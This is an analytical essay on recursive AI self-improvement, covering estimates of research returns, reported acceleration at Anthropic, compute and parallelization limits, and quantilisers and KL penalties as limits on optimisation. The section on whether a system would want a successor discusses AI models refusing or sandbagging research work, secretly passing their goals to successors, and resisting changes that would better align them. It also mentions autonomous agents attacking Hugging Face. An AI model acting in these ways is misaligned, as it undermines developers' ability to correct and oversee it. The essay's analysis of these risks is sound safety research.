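Eth and Davidson start from these figures and adjust them. They think r could be up to twice as high if it included improvements made after a model's initial training, such as fine-tuning and better tools. It could double again because the data measure mostly efficiency and miss new abilities. This gives a range of about 1 to 4, which they lower to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had ever more compute for experiments and a software-only loop would not. The data are therefore only a starting point, and each adjustment is a judgement large enough to move r across the threshold.

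Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill later estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, measuring effort by counts of published papers and their authors. Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates fall between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

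Ho and Whitfill warn against relying on these numbers. Counting papers on language models misses ideas borrowed from other fields, such as residual connections, which came from computer vision. For output, they had only an average rate of improvement, so they had to assume that software progressed at a constant pace. The growth model comes from studies of whole economies, in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply it by orders of magnitude. They also calculate that if experiments need as much compute as companies' spending suggests, holding compute fixed would cut r to about a third of its value, which would put all their estimates below 1.

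Chan and colleagues calculated how fast the loop would run if r stayed near the central estimates and nothing else held it back. Averaging over the three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so λ − β = 0.39. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.
2. A tenfold increase in the growth rate takes log₂(10) ÷ 0.39, or about 8.5 doublings.
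3. At the recent pace, a doubling takes about 4.5 months. Starting from there, nine doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76), or about 17 months.

After roughly a year and a half of full automation, progress would be ten times as fast as it is today, and the software would be several hundred times better on the same hardware.

The average value of λ in this calculation, 1.40, is strange because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would multiply the pace of progress by about 2.6, as if researchers never got in each other's way and greatly helped one another. It may be easier to estimate the ratio of λ to β from such data than to estimate each separately, but the speed of the explosion depends on the difference between them. If both were half as large, r would be the same, but the tenfold increase would take about 32 months. The estimate of 1.5 years is therefore less secure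 than the estimate of r, which is already uncertain.

Chan and colleagues list reasons why estimates of r could be too high or too low. Some software improvements help only with large amounts of compute, so part of the progress credited to research may have come from bigger computers. But treating a better AI researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones could make r too low, because perhaps no number of mediocre researchers can replace one genius.

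### How much AI research AI systems already do

The condition L = C × A holds only when AI systems do all the research. Companies' own figures show them approaching that point quickly. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI systems' share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. By Anthropic's count, AI carried out 1% of the company's research and development with only broad human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August.

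OpenAI uses AI in nearly every part of the company, and agents that run code help train, evaluate and secure its next models. But GPT-6 still failed some research debugging tasks that experienced people could complete in hours or days. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI believes it is on track to build an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028.

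Such figures are hard to convert into a speed-up. Engineers at Anthropic contributed eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A more direct test measures how much faster each new model can make some training code run. According to Tom's Hardware, the result rose from about three times the original speed with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Mythos Preview in April 2026. This is progress on the sort of task the loop needs, although a single well-defined piece of code is much easier to improve than a whole research programme.

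Software developers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up are a poor substitute for measurement, because METR has found that they can be quite unreliable. In METR's trials with developers (2026), early-2025 AI tools made tasks take 19% longer. In a later round, the same developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI and newly recruited ones took 4% less, but both uncertainty ranges included no effect. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the experiment missed some of the developers and tasks that benefit most. In METR's survey of May 2026, the median reported increase in the value of respondents' work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question, and the reported increase in speed was 3 times.

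Anthropic employees claim much larger gains. The Indian Express reports that those using the company's most capable internal model rated themselves on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. An earlier figure of 4 times had already met with disbelief. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that, taken literally, this figure would mean Anthropic gained as much from AI as it would if every technical employee worked four times as fast, including in meetings. Its author thought a gain that large was very unlikely.

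### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between 12 August and 29 October, METR's staff examined internal data that outsiders almost never see, including measurements from each stage of training, the compute each stage used, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for future ones. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR's staff interviewed roughly 15 employees.

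Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, the index had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

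Three later unreleased models make it much harder to argue that AI progress jumped once with Mythos and otherwise continued as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could reach that conclusion.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's view that a wave of hiring, a large amount of new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but could not explain why it lasted so long. METR tentatively guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and the contributions are additive, AI assistance alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate.

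Most of this help still comes from AI assisting people. The 26% of work that AI completes almost alone could not explain a doubling, because even if that work took no time, the remaining 74% would limit the speed-up to 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35. METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more, and found no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in its current view.

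Comparing the doubled pace with the self-reports gives a rough check on both. If employees did 12 times as much effective research and the pace only doubled, λ would be about 0.28, since 12^0.28 ≈ 2. That is a fifth of the value in the calculation by Chan and colleagues, and the loop would accelerate only if β were even smaller. More probably, the self-reports are too high, or they describe a few parts of the job that AI does extremely fast while other parts limit the overall pace. The employees who gave the figure of 12 were also using a model too new to have affected most of the year's progress.

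The estimate of a doubling also has weaknesses. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include models from other companies. METR warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later change. The benchmarks also consist mainly of tasks with checkable answers. But the estimate could be too low, because some growth rates had risen further just before the assessment ended, and the index has sometimes understated how much a model's practical effects grew.

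Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't weigh it for themselves. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that details of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

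The finding matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at about this point. The company reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra reads METR's evidence as showing that it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but agrees that they posed little risk of catastrophe.

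Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's result is strong evidence for the first half of the loop, in which AI labour speeds up research, but it does not show that the acceleration will compound. That depends on r, which is above 1 only if the resulting software adds labour faster than new ideas get harder to find. Even if r is below 1, effective labour can rise sharply and progress speed up for a time while companies are still handing tasks over to AI. Chan and colleagues think automation has not yet raised productivity enough to start an intelligence explosion, but that the newest systems are probably getting close.

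### The case that returns are too low

The writer Ramez Naam argued in a September 2026 guest post on Noah Smith's blog, Noahpinion, that an intelligence explosion is not imminent. Smith later summarised Naam's argument as four reasons. According to Naam, OpenAI's own data show that AI can automate only short stretches of the research process. He also argued that research has diminishing returns, so each gain in capability should speed it up by less than the last, and faster progress would need exponentially more compute and money. He saw no sign yet that AI progress was accelerating. In a second post, he argued that large groups of cooperating agents achieve less than many people believe.

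The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has sped up, but show that each unit of progress has required more resources than the one before. They fitted an economic model of self-improvement to the evidence and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

Of Naam's reasons, the fourth has been weakened most by later evidence. Epoch AI found in April 2026 that three of four public measures of AI capability had accelerated, mostly in programming and mathematics, and METR's assessment now adds evidence from unreleased models. One can still dispute how general the acceleration is. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that Mythos Preview's leap might partly reflect a larger model, or Anthropic's tuning of its models to its internal benchmarks. METR's data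 are evidence against extra compute as the explanation for the whole year's acceleration, but tuning to benchmarks is harder for outsiders to rule out.

The arguments from diminishing returns are correct, but they don't settle whether r is above 1. Even in the accelerating version of Eth and Davidson's example, each doubling takes more papers than the last. A rising cost per step shows that β is above zero, but the loop fades only if that cost rises faster than AI researchers become cheaper. Garicano and Imas's figures are stronger evidence that the loop fades if most of the rising cost is for compute rather than labour, because cheaper AI researchers would then not reduce the largest expense.

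The main argument on the other side comes from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI suddenly became excellent, because a system can check its answers, practise thousands of times and combine ideas from neighbouring fields. Today's AI already works at about ten times human speed, and an automated researcher would also work nights and weekends, so it would do roughly 50 times as much in a week as a person. This is a good reason to expect a large increase in L. But it is weak evidence about β, because AI researchers that made the easy discoveries 50 times faster would also run out of them sooner.

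Researchers in the field are divided along similar lines. Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 of them, from leading AI companies and universities, in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected AI systems to move from assisting researchers to developing AI themselves, but they disagreed about what would follow. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers, who see more of the relevant evidence but also have more reason to believe in their own products. The interviews took place before nearly all of the data from 2026, so opinion may have shifted since.

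### Measurements that would separate the two sides

A large AI company could test the two sides' differing predictions by holding the compute for experiments roughly constant, letting AI labour grow, and measuring r, the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of total research effort. If quality doubled three times while effort doubled twice, r would be 1.5 and the loop would accelerate under full automation, whereas an r of 0.7 would mean the sceptics are right about returns.

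Both quantities are hard to define. Counting effort requires converting AI work into the work of human researchers, and a self-reported 12-fold gain would give a very different answer from a timed trial. Software quality could mean how cheaply a developer can train a model of a given ability or how cheaply they can run one. Existing estimates of r use the cost of training, but the number of AI researchers depends more directly on the cost of running them. Nobody knows whether research effort has the same returns in both cases.

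Ho and Whitfill think that experiments would help more than further statistical analysis of old data. For example, a company could randomly assign compute budgets to its researchers and measure how much the small budgets slow their work. It could also test whether algorithms that work in small training runs keep their advantage in large ones. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide their research spending among people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Without that breakdown, nobody outside a company can tell whether it progressed because new ideas took less money to find or because it spent more.

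## Limits that could slow or end the loop without intervention

Any of several limits could end an intelligence explosion without anyone deciding to stop it. If r is above 1, the loop accelerates at first, but r describes only how research responds to more labour. Each turn of the loop also takes time and uses chips, data and experiments that extra AI researchers can't simply supply. Eventually the software will have little room left to improve.

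### The time each turn takes

On paper, the growth model with r above 1 reaches infinite capability on a definite date. Ord shows that this result depends on treating improvement as continuous. In practice, one system has to do some work before its successor exists, and Ord calls the length of one such turn the generation time. Capability can become infinite by a fixed date only if two conditions hold:

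- The generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many turns fit in before that date.
- The gains from those turns add up without limit.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985 that meets both conditions. In it, AI researchers do all the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes half a year, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, infinitely many doublings finish within four years.

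Capability can become infinite by a finite date only if the loop's turns shorten quickly enough. If successive turns took 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, their total would grow without limit, and capability would stay finite at every date, however large the gain per turn. If each turn took half as long as the last, the total time would be finite, and even tiny gains that shrank in proportion to 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on would add up to infinite capability within it.

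Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines might take decades, and designing a better pretraining process takes months. An agent can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but that loop would soon run out of improvements if the model itself stayed the same.

A minimum generation time prevents computers from reaching infinite speed in a finite time, but growth may still be very fast. If no doubling in Solomonoff's example could take less than three months, computers would double in speed five times in the first four years, then four times a year, a 16-fold annual increase. With a minimum of one week, they would double 52 times in year five alone, a factor of about 4.5 quadrillion.

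Capability can grow faster than any exponential even if every generation takes the same time. If a system starts with a capability of 2 and each generation adds the square of the current level, its capability rises to 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million in four generations. At three months per generation, that takes one year.

Ord himself suggests a less extreme path, in which progress would accelerate while automation shortened each turn of the loop, become a fast exponential once turns could get no shorter, and finally level off. He also warns that even a steady tenfold speed-up would be dangerous, because each year would bring a decade of progress. For anyone trying to correct a proxy between one system and the next, the length of a turn matters more than whether the curve has an asymptote.

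### Whether research needs more chips

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts limited computing power among the strongest objections to an explosion driven by software alone. Researchers need chips to test their ideas. If the number of AI researchers rises a thousandfold while the number of chips stays the same, each has a thousandth as much computing power for experiments.

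The effect depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, extra researchers can make up for fixed compute, for example by designing experiments more carefully. If σ is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort, however many researchers are added. The table uses the standard formula, with labour and compute weighted equally and both starting at 1.

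| AI labour, with compute fixed | Research effort if σ = 0.5 | Research effort if σ = 1 | Research effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 1,000 | 250,500 |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) show that when σ is above 1, the loop explodes if r exceeds 1, the usual condition. When σ is below 1, it explodes only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case, human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

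They estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If firms respond to such a change by using much more compute per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes. Their estimate was 2.58.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, in which useful experiments must be nearly as large as the training runs of the best current models. Those models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive, even though computation became cheaper. The estimate fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

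The data can't show which of the two versions is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each firm and year. For lack of better figures, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every firm always used a third as much compute for research as for training. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, with 90% of research and development compute going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The first version's result also depends on how compute prices are calculated, and a different method lowers its σ to 0.89, just below the threshold. The 2026 paper, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

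Small experiments offer the most obvious way round the compute bottleneck. If researchers can learn from a run a thousandth the size of a frontier model, they can do a thousand times as many with the same compute. A fixed advantage doesn't change whether the loop explodes, but a growing one could, and AI researchers might keep getting better at extrapolating from small runs. In interviews cited in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), AI researchers guessed that a tenfold cut in compute would slow their progress by only 40%. This suggests that researchers could manage with less compute each, though not necessarily with as little as a thousandfold increase in labour would leave them.

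Some better algorithms may also be useless without larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Gundlach and others in which algorithmic progress was faster at large scales, about 2.5-fold a year at the frontier compared with 1.5-fold for small models. On a fixed stock of chips, automated researchers might then design algorithms that nobody had enough compute to use properly. But they would have more reason to look for methods suited to small scales than past researchers did, whose employers kept buying more chips.

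Even a binding compute limit might come too late to prevent a dangerous speed-up. The maximum of 2 in the table follows from the equal weights. If compute had a starting weight of one tenth instead, research effort could rise almost tenfold before levelling off.

### Training runs, data and work that people still do

A new model can take months to train, however quickly AI researchers design it. Developers can shorten a training run by using efficiency gains to train faster instead of to build a more capable model. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought tested the limit from training time in a simulation of the loop by requiring training time to halve whenever the pace of software progress doubled. They roughly estimate that software normally has to double five times before its pace of progress doubles, and that retraining raises this to six. Adding retraining time barely changed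 the simulated chance of fitting more than three years of progress into one.

This workaround depends on further efficiency gains and on training steps that can run faster. Cutting a three-month run to one day takes about 6.5 doublings of training speed. Ord expects training time to reach a minimum eventually. Developers can also improve an existing model through further training or better tools, without starting from scratch.

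Data could be harder to replace. In a 2025 post cited by Cunningham and colleagues, Millidge argued that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, from better filtering of text to carefully made training tasks. Filtering probably gives a one-time gain, whereas AI systems might be able to produce new training tasks indefinitely. Cunningham and colleagues also cite earlier work suggesting that most algorithmic progress makes better use of existing data. If so, data need not become a bottleneck.

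AI systems can practise most easily on tasks where a computer can check the answer. The loop might therefore accelerate in programming and mathematics while judgement improves slowly in fields where answers are harder to check. That would delay many economic effects, but it would do little to help people contain a system, because finding software flaws is one of the skills a system can practise this way.

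People might also still have to do some research tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes AI that does its existing tasks with less compute from AI that takes over tasks only people could do before. If every project needs both AI and human tasks, efficiency gains alone soon stop speeding up research. Research can go at most ten times as fast while people must still do a tenth of the original work, and at most 100 times as fast once their share falls to a hundredth.

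The evidence suggests this share is shrinking unevenly. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on optimisation problems, but do poorly on complex debugging. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview beat human researchers at choosing what to do next in AI research 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

Uneven progress could produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. If training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of a thousand, the total falls only by about half. Further work on that process then saves almost nothing. Some improvements also have low ceilings. A program that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can at most double in speed.

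Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation of whether the loop already sustains itself. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

return to research × gain in research effort per point × response of capability to better algorithms > 1.

They put the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been tripling each year, and they put the last term at about 6.5. Each extra point must therefore raise research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Even if AI had made Anthropic's researchers four times as productive over that period, the gain would be only about 9% per point.

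That suggests the loop was not yet self-sustaining, although the result is an average over a period when the gains were growing. Anthropic employees have since reported a 12-fold gain, which is weak evidence but gives no reason to think the true figure has stopped rising.

### How many researchers can work at once

Ten engineers may finish a project faster than one, but a billion could not redesign a factory in ten minutes. Someone has to try a change and see the result before anyone can build on it. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that the standard growth model leaves out this constraint. In that model, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, even when there are already billions.

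Trammell adds "parallelization technology", the tools and methods that let many researchers divide a problem, avoid repeating each other's work and combine their results. At any moment it sets a maximum on how much research effort is useful, and what happens next depends on how quickly that maximum rises:

| How fast parallelization technology improves | What happens after full automation |
|---|---|
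| At least as fast as research inputs grow | The standard result holds, and the loop explodes if r is above 1 |
| Faster than technology in general, but slower than research inputs | The loop still explodes, but later |
| Only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth | Growth may be faster than before, but doesn't keep accelerating |

Two features of AI research limit how fast it can go. A training run contains steps that must wait for earlier steps, so extra chips allow more runs at once but don't shorten each run. AI systems doing research also have to coordinate, and copies of one model tend to share blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr together.

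AI researchers should still be much easier to coordinate than human ones. New copies can start with everything their predecessors knew and read one another's experiment logs directly, which could greatly raise the maximum useful team size all at once. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had only an improvised message board, yet some of them coordinated the work of hundreds of others. This is some evidence that useful teams can be large, though hacking may be easier to split into separate tasks than research is.

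Trammell notes that hardly anyone has studied how quickly this limit can rise. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents a fixed time to work on the same research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently. Experimenters would record the group size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work, then measure how much that size changes with better coordination tools.

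### Whether a system would want a successor

The limits discussed so far would apply to a system trying to improve as fast as possible. The usual view is that a capable system would try to, since greater intelligence helps with almost any aim. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concludes that AIs able to improve themselves probably will.

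The law professor Peter Salib disputes this in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), which applies the case for AI risk to the AI's own position. People have reason to fear building something more capable than themselves if they can't guarantee its goals. An AI has the same reason if it can't guarantee its successor's goals, because a more capable successor with different goals could get in its way. The economist Joshua Gans had made a similar point with a formal model in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018). He showed that, under some designs, an AI devoted to making paperclips may hold back from creating more powerful systems because it couldn't control them.

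*If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement* draws the boldest conclusion, that a rapid takeoff by a misaligned AI is impossible unless that AI can itself solve alignment. Salib argues more carefully that the outcome depends on when a system becomes able to improve itself, to recognise the danger of doing so, and to align the result. A system has a reason to wait only while it recognises the danger and can't yet remove it. It won't hesitate if it can improve itself before it recognises the danger, and it has no need to wait if it has already solved alignment.

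Salib argues that a system takes the same risk by editing itself as by building a successor, because the edited version might have different goals and would then want to keep them. This is a reply to the objection that a system editing itself isn't creating a rival.

In 2026 Trevor Buteau gave the argument a mathematical form. Buteau, in *The Explosion Afraid of Itself*, considers an agent based on active inference, a theory in which an agent chooses actions to reach preferred outcomes and avoid uncertainty. Such an agent has to predict its successor using its present model of the world. If a change moves its way of perceiving the world by a distance d, the cost of the added uncertainty is at least

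C × d²,

where C is a constant and d is small. Ten equal steps in one direction take the agent 1, 2, 3 and finally 10 steps from its starting point. Judged from that starting point, their combined cost is at least 1² + 2² + … + 10² = 385 times the cost of a single step.

Buteau confirmed this pattern in toy agents with 28 to 1,738 parameters, but did not test whether the penalty would make an agent turn down larger changes. Changing the agent's preferences carries a separate penalty, which weakens if the agent expects to fail at its goals anyway. The penalty would also make a misaligned agent resist changes that made it better aligned. Buteau acknowledges that today's deep-learning systems don't have the required design.

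This limit is also weaker against small edits. The figure of 385 assumes that the original agent judges the whole path in advance. If each new version judges only its own next step, the total cost of ten steps is 10 units instead of 385. Splitting the same change into more, smaller steps lowers the total further, so a sequence of cautious agents could drift a long way without any of them facing a large cost.

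A system can also gain power without changing its goals, by running faster or making more copies of itself. A commenter on *truepath's shortform* suspects that alignment is much easier for a system extending its own abilities than for someone building a new kind of mind. Copies may still come into conflict or diverge as they learn, but a system can make them without solving the whole alignment problem.

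Competition weakens the argument too. A system that is reluctant to build a successor might still build one because it expects a rival's system to do so. And if 99 systems refuse and one agrees, the next generation comes from the one that agreed.

The most damaging reply is that the system may not get to decide whether to build a successor. A commenter in *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively* expects developers to make their models do the work as soon as they can. Anthropic and OpenAI already use AI to help build the next models, and neither waits for a model to want a successor. A reluctant model could refuse or do the work badly, but developers would probably treat that as a fault and train it away. The model might also do the work and secretly give the successor its own goals. Ord warns that a single misaligned AI could corrupt every later system in this way. Reluctance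 could therefore slow the loop, but it is not a reliable limit.

### How much room is left

Every improving technology eventually runs into a limit, and Ord lists several that could stop an intelligence explosion at different levels short of perfect intelligence. Silicon chips or neural networks might reach their best possible performance well below what physics allows. Training data might lack what a system needs to learn. The process could also stall early because the system that started it wasn't good enough.

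Forethought's simulation is the most detailed attempt to estimate how far software progress could go. It starts when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Compute stays fixed, and nobody pauses the work for safety. Software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. The returns to research, r, start between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and fall steadily to zero as the software approaches its limit. From the median start, r drops below 1 a sixth of the way to that limit, and progress then begins to slow.

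To estimate that distance, Davidson and Houlden started with the human brain, which they think performs about 10²⁴ calculations over a lifetime of learning. They assumed that training the first fully automated AI researcher would take about 10²⁸ calculations, so matching the brain's efficiency would be a 10,000-fold gain, or four orders of magnitude. To allow for uncertainty, they used a range of two to six orders of magnitude.

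They then guessed how much more efficient than the brain a learning system could be:

| Possible improvement on human learning | Guessed gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| More data for a brain of that size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10 times |
| Better-quality data | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
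| Better learning rules | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying the low guesses gives a gain of about 7,000-fold, and multiplying the high ones gives about 90 trillion-fold. Davidson and Houlden thought the upper figure counted some gains twice, so they reduced it to 10 billion. Adding the distance to the brain brings the total to between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude. Effective training compute, which combines hardware and software gains, has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this total equals 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace.

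They put the chance of more than three years of progress in one year at about 60%, and of more than ten years at about 20%. The chances of the same progress within four months are about 40% and 10%. In a variant where AI assistance builds up gradually before full automation, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%.

The simulation's percentages follow from stated guesses, and critics have objected that such an elaborate calculation makes those guesses look more precise than they are. They ask why better learning rules should bring a gain of 3 to 30 times when no known law of physics rules out 300 or 3 million. One author agreed that this estimate was especially speculative and that a wider range would be fair, which would make very large explosions more likely. The simulation could also overestimate progress, because it sets σ at 1. If σ were lower, fixed compute would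 stop progress long before software reached its limit.

Even a modest result would take AI far beyond human researchers. Davidson and Houlden illustrate six years of progress, a millionfold gain in effective compute, as a move from 30,000 AI researchers thinking at 30 times human speed to 30 million thinking at 120 times, with each researcher also considerably more capable. If progress stopped at some limit above that level, Millidge's fear of literally unbounded optimisation power would still be wrong.

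His argument about proxies doesn't depend on optimisation being unlimited, however. In the earlier example with heavy-tailed errors, searching a million options left the winner with almost no true value, so even a firm limit of a million options would be far too high for that proxy. Natural ceilings depend on chips, data and the efficiency of learning, which are unrelated to the situations in which people checked the proxy. People would therefore have to set a limit low enough to keep it reliable.

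## Limiting how hard an AI system optimises

A developer could build such a limit into the rule a system uses to choose its actions. Most proposals restrict how far the system may stray from a base policy to get a higher proxy score. The base policy might be a language model's behaviour before reward training, or how people do a task.

### Choosing at random from the best options

The quantiliser, designed by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has the clearest guarantee. It ranks the base policy's options by proxy score and picks one at random from the top fraction q (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). If the base policy is human behaviour and q is 0.01, it picks from the highest-scoring 1% of the things a person might do. At q = 1 it imitates the base policy, and as q approaches zero it becomes an ordinary maximiser.

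Discarding everything below the top fraction makes each remaining option at most 1/q times as likely as before. For any kind of harm, therefore,

expected harm ≤ expected harm under the base policy ÷ q.

Suppose people doing a certain task cause a disaster once in a million attempts. A quantiliser with q = 0.001 then causes a disaster in at most one in a thousand attempts, even if every disastrous option has an excellent proxy score. If q is one in a million, the limit on the probability of disaster rises to 1, which guarantees nothing, because the one disastrous option in a million could have the highest score.

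In Yudkowsky's unit, a quantiliser with q = 0.001 applies about 10 bits of optimisation, and one with q = 0.000001 applies about 20. A quantiliser therefore provides much of what Millidge asked for, which was a fixed amount of optimisation power with a known limit on the damage. It is also easy to approximate when q is not too small. A developer can draw a thousand options from the base policy and keep the best, which makes any option at most a thousand times as likely as it was under the base policy.

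The random choice is essential. The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* considers an agent that adjusts each option's score for how unusual the option is, then picks the option with the highest total. Such an agent still settles on one option, and nothing limits that option's hidden harm. Taylor also proved that no other rule achieves a higher expected proxy score with the same guarantee.

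Choosing q means weighing a higher score against more possible harm. In the next table, the base policy's proxy scores follow a standard normal distribution, and the policy causes an average of 0.01 units of harm that the proxy misses.

| q | Average proxy score | Maximum expected hidden harm | Guaranteed net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.1 | 1.65 |
| 0.025 | 2.34 | 0.4 | 1.94 |
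| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 10 | −6.63 |

Here the best guarantee comes from choosing among the top fortieth or so, which is quite mild optimisation. If the scores hardly vary, plain imitation is better, because choosing from a smaller top fraction adds risk and gains almost nothing.

The guarantee limits harm but does not preserve hidden benefits. If half the base policy's options have a hidden value of +1,000 and half −1,000, they cancel out on average, but a quantiliser with q = 0.5 might select exactly the harmful half. If hidden benefits and harms can both be unlimited, only exact imitation of the base policy is safe. This could matter for ordinary human actions, many of which have large long-term effects that nobody foresees.

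MIRI also reports that quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. At q = 0.5, a quantiliser can make a given choice twice as likely, so over twenty separate choices it can make a disastrous combination 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely. A developer can avoid this by applying the limit to a whole plan instead of each step. For AI research, that would mean choosing at random from the top thousandth of entire research projects, which is roughly as good as taking the best of a thousand human projects. That could be very useful, but it would not deliver the years of progress in months that a company might want.

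### Staying close to the base policy

The KL penalty that developers already use on language models is a softer limit. With it, they train the model to maximise

average proxy score − β × KL divergence from the base policy,

where β is the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that does best under this rule. Its probability for each answer is proportional to

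base policy's probability × exp(score ÷ β).

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as updating a belief, with the base policy as the starting belief and the scores as evidence. The penalty makes high-scoring answers more likely but rules out nothing the base policy might do.

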